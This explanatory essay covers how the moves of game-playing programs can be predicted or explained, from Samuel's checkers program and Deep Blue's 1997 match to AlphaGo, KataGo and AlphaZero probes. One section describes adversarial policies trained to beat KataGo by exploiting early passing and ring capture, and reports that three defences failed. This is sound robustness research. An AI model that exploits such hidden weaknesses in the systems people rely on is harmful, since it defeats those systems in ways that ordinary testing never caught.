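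Samuel and Wiener also agreed more than they seem to. The bottle factory goes wrong because the computer does exactly what its instructions say, which is Samuel's own premise. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Samuel never came to share Wiener's fears. In later comments on Wiener's work, which include a discussion of *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still referred to an "obsession with the dangers of automation".

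### Surprise, explanation and originality

Sylvie Delacroix objected in 2021 that Turing had replaced the idea of originating something with surprise, which Lovelace never mentioned. Delacroix argues that surprise is neither necessary nor sufficient for originating something. A rainbow can surprise someone without originating anything, and a friend's original theorem may not surprise people who know the friend well. She also distinguishes trivial surprises, which arise because people can't store and process enough information, from those that make people rethink their understanding of something. Turing's examples from his own hasty calculations are trivial in this sense.

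This limited point seems right, so Samuel's failure to foresee the weights does not show that his program originated anything. But Turing's examples still refute the claim that programmers foresee everything their programs do, because even a trivial surprise is a counterexample. Delacroix's own account of originality is more demanding. To originate something, one has to make an effort to challenge what other people expect while remaining intelligible to them. By this standard even AlphaGo's move 37, which made Go experts rethink their strategy, does not count as original, and Samuel's program clearly doesn't either. Someone who cares only about the quality of the result, and not the effort behind it, has no obvious reason to accept the standard.

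In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a different criterion, called the Lovelace test. A program passes if it produces an output and neither its designer nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how. The program must be able to repeat the process that produced the output, so a hardware fault doesn't count. The designer may take time to study the program, so an output that only surprises them isn't enough.

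The computer scientist Mark Riedl objected in 2014 that no program can pass the test, because anyone with the resources to build it could also explain its output, given enough time. The objection is very strong for a repeatable deterministic program, since the designer can run it again and keep a full trace. Defenders of the test could reply that a trace is not an explanation. Samuel could have printed all 1,039 sets of adjustments without learning why, in checkers terms, that one combination deserved the largest weight. But if the test requires an explanation in checkers terms, a program could pass merely because its designer was a poor player, which seems too easy.

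### Checkers is a draw

Samuel chose checkers partly because nobody then knew a method that guaranteed at least a draw. One has been known since 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a proof that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They had begun in 1989 with a program called Chinook, which took the world title in 1994 when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of ill health after six drawn games.

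For the proof, the group's computers worked backwards from finished games to find the correct result for every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion positions. They also searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached positions they had already solved. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, but the forward search needed only about 10^14 of them, because a proof that Black can avoid losing has to consider every move by White but only one good reply to each. The same method, with the colours exchanged, shows that White can avoid losing too.

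Anyone can therefore say that a game between two perfect players will end in a draw, but very few people could predict its moves, and often several different moves preserve the draw. The proof wouldn't have helped anyone predict the game between Samuel's program and Nealey, because neither side played perfectly. But a program that takes its moves from the proof will never lose from the opening position, whoever it plays.

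## Deep Blue in 1997: one move from a bug, one from search

No one has a proof like that for chess, and in May 1997 the builders of IBM's chess machine Deep Blue did not know whether it would beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He had won their first match in 1996 by four points to two. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017), Murray Campbell, one of the designers, recalls that he thought the match would most likely be drawn, and that he still expected a drawn match going into the sixth and last game. Deep Blue won that game in 19 moves and the match by 3½ to 2½.

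People still argue about two moves Deep Blue made in its 1997 match against Kasparov. The one in the first game came from a programming error. In the second game, an ordinary search produced a move that looked so human that Kasparov suspected a person had chosen it.

### How the machine worked

Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips that could only play chess. As Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) explain in *Deep Blue*, one processor searched the top of the tree and passed positions to the others, which searched a few moves further and passed positions to the chips. The chips searched the last few moves and scored the resulting positions. In searches of more than a minute, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second.

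The evaluation function had over 8,000 features, such as pins, trapped pieces and king safety. They were built into the chips' circuits, so the team could change a feature's weight but could not add a feature without making new chips. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell says that the team guessed the first weights based on their experience with an earlier machine. The team then watched Deep Blue play and adjusted the weights.

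The designers also wanted to guard against simple mistakes, so Deep Blue examined every sequence of moves to a minimum depth, which averaged about 12 half-moves in three minutes. Stockfish, by contrast, discards most branches early. Deep Blue followed some lines much further, mainly those in which a player has very few reasonable replies.

The designers describe this parallel search as non-deterministic. As with Stockfish on several threads, two searches of the same position could go differently. This made the machine hard to debug, because a fault might not recur when the team set up the same position again.

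Most of the debugging started from moves that looked wrong. Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster, played against the machine nearly every day and sent the team notes on anything suspicious, including moves that appeared only briefly in its printed continuation. Campbell then had to find out whether the fault was in the search, the evaluation, or Benjamin's judgment. The team sometimes investigated a supposed bug at length before finding that every other move would have lost or made the position much worse. Campbell attributes this to "censors" that rule out most moves before people consider them. People's censors are nearly always right but have small gaps, and the program doesn't have them.

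Campbell says that a chess program can play reasonable chess despite horrendous errors in its code, because the search makes up for them. So whether the program's moves looked strange or sensible was poor evidence of whether it had a bug.

### The rook move in game 1

According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, Deep Blue's last move in game 1 was 44...Rd1, meaning that on move 44 Black moved a rook to d1 (column d, row 1), at the far end of the board. Kasparov, playing White, had two pawns side by side on the sixth row, each two steps from becoming a queen. Deep Blue was losing, but it could have prolonged the game by giving check with the rook on f5. After it played Rd1 instead, Kasparov advanced a pawn and the game ended.

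Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, writes in his book *Behind Deep Blue* that the move came from a bug the team already knew about. In a training match, the same bug had made a smaller version of the machine give up a pawn for no chess reason. The bug involved how the program handled its time, and it had troubled the team for over a month. Joseph Hoane, who worked on the software, fixed it that night. A participant in an online discussion with the chess programmer Robert Hyatt, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, quotes the relevant pages of Hsu's book.

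Campbell gave a similar account to the statistician Nate Silver, who published it in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). In that version, the machine chose the move at random, and Kasparov took it as a sign of deep intelligence. If a program calculates that every move loses, it might choose one that looks absurd to a person because the natural move loses sooner. By this reasoning, 44...Rd1 was evidence that Deep Blue had looked extremely far ahead.

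"Random" probably means that the move had nothing to do with the merits of the position, not that the program chose it by chance. Hyatt at first called the story nonsense, since nobody would deliberately write a chess program that picks random moves, but another participant answered that a bug could make the choice random in effect. Hsu also writes that the machine "intended" to give the check on f5. This use of the word is fairly easy to explain, since the search had presumably settled on the check and the program played another move.

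The bug and its repair are well documented, since two of the designers give accounts that agree on the main point. The move's effect on Kasparov is much less certain. Nate Silver suggests that it led him to overestimate the machine and so contributed to his defeat, but this is speculation about his state of mind. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes him as exuberant when he met the audience after game 1. It also quotes a passage he wrote soon after the match, in which he calls game 2 the decisive one and says it "left a scar in my memory", but does not mention the rook move.

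Kasparov's later account of game 6, quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki, gives yet another explanation. He knew that his seventh move invited White to sacrifice a knight, but he believed that machines don't give up a piece for a pawn unless they calculate a concrete gain. Deep Blue sacrificed at once, and he concluded that its programmers had stored the move in advance. By his own account, his mistake about what the machine would do did cost him a game, and it had nothing to do with 44...Rd1.

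One piece of indirect evidence supports Nate Silver's story. Before he saw the pages from Hsu's book, Hyatt suggested that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move Deep Blue could find, which would have required an extremely deep search. Hyatt had written a strong chess program, yet he saw a purpose in what was only an error. Kasparov could easily have done the same on the night of the game. But this doesn't show that Kasparov was still thinking about the move a week later, and even after accepting that the bug was real, Hyatt still considered the rest of the story idle speculation.

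### The bishop move in game 2

Deep Blue played White in game 2. After 35 moves, each side had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and seven pawns, but White had more room. Both white rooks stood on the a-column behind a pawn that could capture one of Black's, while Black's bishop was stuck behind a black pawn on e5.

The natural plan was 36.Qb6, which sends the queen in to collect pawns. Grandmasters in the audience predicted it, according to The Independent's *Chess* column. The grandmaster John Nunn, whose notes appear in Albert Silver's *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015), worked out that White would win two pawns but give Black time to push the e5 pawn one square, which opens lines for the queen and the bishop behind it. Most chess programs of the time took the pawns.

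Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns with 36.axb5 axb5, then played 37.Be4, putting White's bishop directly in front of Black's e5 pawn. Pawns can't capture straight ahead, so the pawn could not move and Black's bishop stayed shut in. Nunn writes that advancing that pawn had been Black's only chance of counterplay. White's queen and rooks could now break through slowly, and Kasparov resigned eight moves later.

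After game 3, Kasparov publicly suggested that human players might have been making the moves. Schaeffer and Plaat report his reasoning. He knew how computers played and thought only the best players in the world could find 37.Be4, yet the same machine had missed an "easy" draw at the end of the game. Kasparov had missed it too, resigning when he could have forced it by perpetual check, as people analysing the game on the internet soon discovered.

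A person who can see the point of 37.Be4 would probably see the draw as well, so Kasparov's suspicion would have been fair about a human player. It was a bad inference about a search, because what a search finds depends on how many moves away it is. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that Deep Blue could search deep enough to reach the consequences of 37.Be4, but the endless checks that led to the draw were slightly too far ahead.

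### The log for move 37

IBM released the complete logs of the games in 2000, according to ChessBase's *Komodo 8*. Hyatt reproduces the part for move 37. Like most chess programs, Deep Blue searched the position repeatedly, one step deeper each time. Each search is called an iteration. The times in the log appear to be in seconds and the scores in hundredths of a pawn.

| Iteration | Best move so far | Score | Time |
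|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Qb6 | 53 | 9 |
| 10 | Qb6 | 55 | 33 |
| 11 | Qb6, then Be4 | 32, then 37 | 182 |
| 12 (unfinished) | Be4 | 37 | 199 |

For ten iterations, Deep Blue's top choice was Qb6, the queen move that people expected of a computer. In the eleventh, the move's score fell from 55 to 32. Programmers call this "failing low", meaning that a move's score turns out worse than the assumed score. The program then compared the other moves with this lower score, and Be4 came out ahead with 37. The search ran out of time during the twelfth iteration, and the machine played Be4.

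The margin was 5 points, about a twentieth of a pawn, and it depended on how long the machine searched. Campbell says in the Computer History Museum interview that the team once considered having Deep Blue answer every move within five or ten seconds to put Kasparov under pressure, but were too scared to try it. Judging by the log, Deep Blue would then have played 37.Qb6, a move nobody would have called human.

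Before the logs were public, Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that the machine spent roughly 15 minutes on 37.Be4. The log shows a little over three minutes, close to the machine's normal allowance.

The log only summarizes the search, so it can't fully explain the decision. At its average speed, Deep Blue could examine about 25 billion positions in 199 seconds, but the entry for move 37 is about a dozen lines long and omits the reply that lowered the score of Qb6. Hyatt gave the position to his own program, Crafty, which also began with Qb6 and later switched to Be4. Both programs at first predicted that Black would exchange a pair of rooks and retreat the bishop. Crafty then found that Black does better to move the other rook to a8, which leads to the exchange of all the rooks and then the queens, and leaves White with a much smaller advantage. Deep Blue may well have found the same reply, but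 this is a guess based on Crafty's search.

Hyatt concludes that Kasparov miscalculated, because 37.Qb6 does not win a pawn. Schaeffer and Plaat think it does win material but gives Black compensation. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing 37.Qb6 with 36.Qb6. Nunn's line, in which White wins two pawns, starts with the earlier move, before the exchange on b5.

### Whether the log answers the suspicion

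If the log is genuine, the machine found the move by itself, which Kasparov had doubted. In a 2015 comment under Silver's article, Benjamin wrote that IBM had given him copies in 1997. Another reader objected that IBM could have edited the logs before publishing them, and that only a demonstration on the same machine with the same settings would have settled it. IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, so there was no demonstration.

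A demonstration would have been less conclusive than this reader supposed. If a rerun had produced 37.Be4, that would have counted strongly against human help. But 37.Qb6 would have proved very little, because the search was non-deterministic and the margin was 5 points, so an honest rerun might have produced that move too.

Later programs provide better evidence. Komodo 8, a strong 2014 program, chose 36.axb5 and calculated 37.Be4 as the follow-up. It also rated 36.Qb6 as good for White, provided White then plays Be4 before taking the pawns. Campbell said in 2005 that modern programs, given enough time, could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue played. This evidence refutes Kasparov's main premise, that no computer could have found such a move, though it doesn't prove what happened in the machine room in 1997.

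### What each explanation is good for

So far 37.Be4 has two explanations, and both can be true. In the log, the score of Qb6 drops and Be4 overtakes it, which explains how the program got from the position to the move. Nunn explains that the move is good because the bishop stops the pawn on e5 and leaves Black with no counterplay. His explanation would be just as correct if a person had played the move or the machine had picked it by accident, so we can't learn from it what the program did. Nunn himself asked in 1997 whether Deep Blue had avoided the pawn-grabbing line through deep analysis or some subtle piece of programming.

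The evaluation function supplies a third kind of explanation. The designers write that it gave credit to a rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, since the capture would open the column for the rook. In game 2, Deep Blue had both rooks behind such a pawn by move 25 and did not capture until move 36. A simpler evaluation that rewarded only open columns would have favored capturing early more strongly. An engineer needs to know what the evaluation rewards in order to make the machine play differently, but this explains a tendency over many moves and has little to do with why 37.Be4 scored 5 points higher than 37.Qb6.

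There is no chess reason for 44...Rd1, and anyone who looks for one will be misled. The useful explanation is the bug report, which shows why the machine did something its designers did not intend.

If someone had kept a full trace of both moves, with every step on every chip, it would solve some of the remaining puzzles, such as which reply lowered the score of Qb6. But the traces of both moves would contain the same kinds of entries: numbers read, compared and stored. The steps that led to 44...Rd1 followed from the code just as strictly as those that led to 37.Be4, and no entry would be marked as a mistake. To call one a mistake, one has to know what Hoane and his colleagues meant the time-control code to do, which isn't in the trace. The trace also wouldn't show why a feature had one weight and not another, or whether the same move would have come out if the processors had finished their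 work in a slightly different order.

### A verdict that depends on the size of a table

In *Bug in Multiple Chess Programs*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2007) gives an example where even a repeatable program is hard to explain. He ran the program Toga II on a single processor and gave it a position from the analysis of a game between the grandmasters Veselin Topalov and Vladimir Kramnik. The position is a draw with correct play, but many programs misjudge it. Toga II misjudged it when Regan allowed 64 megabytes of memory for storing positions, but not when he restarted the program with 32 megabytes.

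Chess programs store the scores of positions they have already searched, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. To find a stored score quickly, the program gives each position a key of 64 binary digits, calculated from which piece stands on which square. There are 2^64 possible keys, but Regan cites estimates of between 2^136 and 2^154 legal positions, so many positions must share a key. If two of these come up in the same search, the program may use the score of one for the other. The table of stored scores also has limited room, and many programs overwrite old entries with new ones, so the table's size affects which scores are still there when the program looks for them.

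Usually a wrong score deep in the tree makes no difference because a better move makes it irrelevant, but occasionally it spreads to the top. Regan reports that this made the program Shredder blunder a bishop and lose a tournament game in 2005. He reproduced the blunder, but only with a very small table of 2 megabytes.

Regan could also reverse the effect in Toga II without changing the size of the table. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and Toga II's evaluation depends slightly on this count. He set up the same position with the count starting one move later. This changed the scores by a minuscule amount, which was enough to reverse the result.

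It is true that Toga II misjudged the position because it had 64 megabytes instead of 32, and that this small change in the setting would have led to a different verdict. But this explanation is useless to a chess player. It isn't much use to a programmer either, since 32 megabytes is not a better setting in general and the effect was reversed with the other move count. Regan had no doubt that shared keys were the cause, but he had not found out which positions were being confused. He thought that finding out would take much larger tests and changes to the program's code.

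## Go programs: a move nobody expected and a weakness nobody foresaw

Deep Blue scored positions with a formula that people had designed, so its team could at least say what each feature was for. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, had no such formula. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one. In the second game it played a move that its developers had not expected.

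In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it has at least one empty point next to it, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of these points. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. A search like Deep Blue's can't look far ahead with so many moves, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring a Go position.

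### How AlphaGo chose a move

Silver and colleagues describe the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Lee played a later version.

The team first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in games it had not seen. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. The team used the copy to generate another 30 million positions, each from a different game, and trained a value network on them to predict the winner.

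AlphaGo's developers went back to the original policy network for the search because the program played better with it. They presume this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves, while the stronger copy concentrates on a single one.

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a search tree through many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the program has not yet evaluated. The value network estimates who will win from there, and a much faster and cruder policy plays the game to the end. The program averages the two results and uses this to update the running average of every move on the path. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so a move with an average of 0.3 has an estimated 65% chance of winning.

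At each step down the tree, the simulation follows the move a with the largest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the move so far, P(a) is the probability the policy network gives it, and N(a) is its number of visits, meaning the simulations that have gone through it. N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant, which the team set to 5. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as a move's visits increase. If a move gets no visits, its bonus slowly rises as the other moves are visited. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits, because a high average may come from only a few lucky simulations.

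This rule can override the policy network. Suppose the only legal moves are A and B, and the network gives A 99% and B 1%. Simulations through A average 0.1 and those through B average 0.3, but the program can't compute these averages until it runs the simulations. To keep the arithmetic simple, the averages stay fixed and an untried move counts as 0.

| Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B | Next simulation |
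|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.10 + 0.490 = 0.590 | 0 + 0.500 = 0.500 | A |
| 121 | 0 | 0.10 + 0.446 = 0.546 | 0 + 0.550 = 0.550 | B |
| 121 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.448 = 0.548 | 0.30 + 0.276 = 0.576 | B |
| 121 | 2 | 0.10 + 0.450 = 0.550 | 0.30 + 0.185 = 0.485 | A |

B gets its first visit only after 121 visits to A, but then starts catching up. After 1,000 simulations, A leads by about 757 visits to 243. B overtakes A at around 2,400 simulations and leads by about 7,500 visits to 2,500 after 10,000. A program would therefore play A if it stopped at 1,000 simulations and B if it stopped at 10,000. AlphaGo guarded against stopping too early by extending the search if the most visited move did not have the highest average.

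If the policy network had given B a probability of 1 in 10,000, the program would have run about 58,000 simulations before first visiting B.

### Move 37

On move 37 of game 2, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Traditional teaching advises against this because it lets White take solid territory along the side. The move shocked commentators, and Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game.

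Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes it as a move with "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". David Silver, who led the team, looked up the figure after the game and told *Wired* that it was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play there. On that reading, it doesn't mean that AlphaGo was unlikely to play the move or that the move was unlikely to work. His account fits the design, since P comes from a network trained to predict human moves. Strictly, the figure estimates how often players like those on the internet server would choose that point in that position. The estimate may not be very accurate. The 57% measures how often the network's first choice was right, which is little evidence of how accurate its smallest probabilities are.

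The developers could also check the rest of the search. For a move from an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues show the policy network's probabilities, the average results, each move's share of the visits and the program's predicted continuation. With the same numbers for move 37, the team could confirm that the search had selected a move to which the policy network gave a very low probability, but they could not tell why the value network rated the resulting positions highly. Thore Graepel, another member of the team, told *Wired* that they had no idea what moves the program would come up with.

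People can still explain such moves in Go terms. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, despite a Go proverb that playing there leads only to defeat. Baker and Fan explain that this kept White's stones separated, and that AlphaGo then slowly wore down White's influence from above and below. Like Nunn's account of Deep Blue's bishop move, this explains why the moves were good. But Baker and Fan also write that AlphaGo "judges it worthwhile" to keep the stones apart, which is a claim about the program. The value network outputs a single number, which contains nothing about separated stones. To support the claim, someone would have to look inside the network, as researchers later did with chess programs.

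Some of AlphaGo's habits are much easier to explain. Shin Jin-seo, now the world's top-ranked player, says in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’* that AlphaGo's style was to treat a win by half a point as good enough. In training, every win counted as +1 whatever the margin, so AlphaGo got no extra reward for a bigger win.

Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, until move 37 convinced him it was creative. But move 37 did come from calculating probabilities, so if the move was creative, a machine that calculates probabilities can be creative. Delacroix would deny that the move was creative, for the reasons she gave in 2021.

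### Whether AlphaGo would play it again

*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) separates two versions of this question. One is whether a second AlphaGo, trained from scratch in the same way, would play the move. Bailey thinks this is clearly not inevitable, because training involves many random choices, such as which earlier version the network plays against. This kind of move might never come up in the second program's games against itself, so the program might never learn that such moves are good. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how likely a second AlphaGo would be to find the move.

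The same trained program might not play the move again from the same position, because its search could vary even though its networks would be identical. The fast policy picked moves at random when it played games out, and the program randomly rotated or reflected the board before each evaluation. AlphaGo also ran its simulations on many threads at once, so, like Deep Blue, it was not repeatable in practice.

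Bailey goes too far in concluding that AlphaGo could "easily" have played something else. Random variation tends to average out over many simulations, so if move 37 was clearly ahead, nearly every rerun would have produced it. If it was barely ahead, as Deep Blue's 37.Be4 was, a rerun might well have produced a different move. Settling this would require knowing the size of the lead or doing a large number of reruns.

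Bailey also wondered whether the search might never have tried the move. Under the published rule, an unvisited move's bonus keeps growing, so the search would eventually try it, but it might have run out of time first.

### Move 78 and the program's collapse

Lee lost the first three games. In game 4, he played move 78, a white stone wedged between black ones in the centre, and AlphaGo answered it badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 but only "realised" this at around move 87. He then explained that by "realised" he meant the output of the value network, which was about 70% at move 79 and dropped sharply at move 87. AlphaGo went on to play several moves that even amateurs could see were bad, and eventually resigned.

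Google DeepMind gives a probability of one in 10,000 for move 78 too, which suggests an explanation. If the policy network gave Lee's move almost no chance, the search would have spent very few simulations on it, so the program would have hardly examined the resulting position. But move 37 had the same low figure, and the search found it. The difference may be that move 37 was a choice at the top of the tree, where every simulation starts. An opponent's reply is further down, where only some of the simulations arrive, so the search can take far longer to try an unlikely one. This is only a plausible guess, and it doesn't explain why the value network's estimate took eight moves to reflect the damage.

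### Expecting a win without expecting the moves

Graepel had no idea what AlphaGo would play, but anyone who had seen its results could sensibly bet on it to beat a strong amateur. In 2008 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explained how both can be true. He drew on the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who had found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself, because he would have to work out what they would do. Similarly, if Yudkowsky could predict each of Kasparov's chess moves, he could play as well as Kasparov. He can't, but he still expects Kasparov to beat him, because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it.

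He illustrated the point with an imaginary opponent, a machine that chooses its moves at random, giving each move the same probability he thinks Kasparov has of playing it. He has the same expectations about the machine's next move as about Kasparov's, but he would expect the machine to lose to Kasparov. So his belief that Kasparov is strong must be more than a set of predictions about single moves.

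The Elo rating system puts a number on such expectations. If A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), then A's expected score per game, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)).

Silver and colleagues rated the larger version of AlphaGo at 3,140 and Fan Hui at 2,908. With a 232-point difference, AlphaGo should win about 79% of the games, since 1/(1 + 10^(−232/400)) ≈ 0.79. In October 2015 they played five formal games and five faster informal ones, and AlphaGo won eight of the ten. The close match between the expected and actual results is less impressive than it looks, because the team had used the same ten games to relate Fan Hui's rating to those of the programs.

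AlphaGo's policy network resembles Yudkowsky's imaginary machine, since it was trained to predict the moves of players ranked 6 to 9 dan (high amateur grades). When it chose moves without any search, its rating was 1,517. Zen, a commercial program that had reached 6 dan on the same server, was rated 1,888. By the formula, the network would win only about 11% of its games against Zen, although it could often predict what a player of that rank would do.

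### A player that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

The Elo formula gives each player a single number, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more reliably. This works well for ordinary players, but in 2022 researchers deliberately trained a program for which it fails.

David Wu released KataGo in 2019 as a free program that learns mainly by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo's successors did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to beat it. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In its search, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

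Their first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker steered KataGo into positions where KataGo passed too early and lost on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then allowed KataGo to pass only when passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another attacker against KataGo with this rule, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and this attacker found a quite different weakness. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, surrounds the ring from outside, and gradually fills the empty points next to the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring but doesn't, and the attacker captures all of it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one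 move before the capture.

More search helps KataGo resist the attack but does not stop it. In this table, a visit is one simulation of the tree search, and the attacker always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour even on a very good home computer.

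The attacker wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. No single set of ratings can fit all three matchups, because the attacker's rating would have to be about 620 points above KataGo's and also below the amateurs'.

People can learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an internet server, and even won after giving it nine handicap stones, which the weaker player places before the game starts. With nine stones, a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. By 2023, when Wang and colleagues published the final version of their paper, other people had used the attack to beat several other strong programs.

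Before this attack, anyone would have predicted that KataGo would beat any human, and thousands of games supported that prediction. Nearly all of those games were against opponents trying to play good Go, so they justified the prediction only for such opponents, but people had applied it to everyone. KataGo had been public for about three years and many professionals studied with it, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Beginners can learn to defend against the attack, which makes it harder to say that KataGo understands what it means to capture a group.

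### Three defences

The obvious response was to train KataGo against the ring attack. From December 2022, a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, started from positions in which the attack was already under way. The old attacker soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

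Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this work in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, testing three defences. The first was KataGo's own use of this training, which had more than doubled by then. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer instead of the usual kind of network. The usual network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that it learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. If so, a network with a different structure might not have the problem.

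All three defences failed against newly trained attackers.

| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers captured rings, which varied in size and shape. The differences look slight to a person, but the defended networks did not apply what they had learned about one shape to the next. The vision transformer's result also counts against Wu's account, at least as a complete explanation. Tseng and colleagues think the likely remaining cause is training by self-play, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

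Researchers also found a weakness unrelated to rings in the December 2023 version of KataGo. One attacker set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to recapture, but the rule against repeating an earlier position prevented this. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but far fewer when KataGo searched more. KataGo's network receives the moves this rule forbids as input, so missing information can't explain the weakness.

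The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack also took fairly little computing power. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if someone finds a way to produce them with less computing power. For now, one can predict that a defended KataGo will beat the attackers it has trained against, but not that it will beat a new one.

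There seems to be no published test of this kind on KataGo's networks from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether they still have the weakness.

### Shin Jin-seo's win in 2026

In September 2026, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that on 21 July Shin had become the first human to defeat KataGo. This is wrong, because Pelrine and others had beaten KataGo years earlier. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes Shin's result more carefully, as the first official series win under the competition's handicap conditions.

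Shin played Black with a two-stone handicap, so he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts this advantage at roughly 18 points. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*, Shin had five hours per game plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020.

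| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won, Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

In game 3 Shin avoided complicated fighting and built up territory, and nothing in the reports suggests that he captured a ring, so we learn very little from the match about the weakness that Wang and colleagues found. The match doesn't show that humans have caught up either. In International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, Shin says that winning an even game is currently impossible, and after the match he would not claim that he could consistently win with a two-stone handicap.

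The result was still hard to foresee. Shin said that before the organisers invited him, he had never lost a practice game against KataGo with three stones and never won one with two. A forecast based on those games would have given him almost no chance. He then prepared specifically for this opponent and began to win some games with two stones.

The forecasts made during the games need the same caution. In game 1, a program briefly estimated Shin's winning chances at above 99%, but he lost. Such an estimate usually comes from a value network trained on self-play, in which case it predicts how the game would end if strong programs played both sides from then on. KataGo's 99% estimate just before it lost a ring had the same limitation, because its opponent was not playing like KataGo.

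## Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero: explaining a move from inside the network

A value network like AlphaGo's calculates many intermediate numbers to produce a single score for a position, and anyone who has a copy of the network can print them all. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind developed after AlphaGo, learned chess only by playing against itself. Its network has 20 layers, or stages of calculation, each of which uses the results of the one before. For one chess position, each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. Unlike the features in Deep Blue's formula, none of them has a label.

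Researchers have two main tools for connecting these numbers with chess. They use a probe to look for a particular piece of information in the activations, and an intervention to change some activations and see whether the network then ranks a different move first.

### How a probe works

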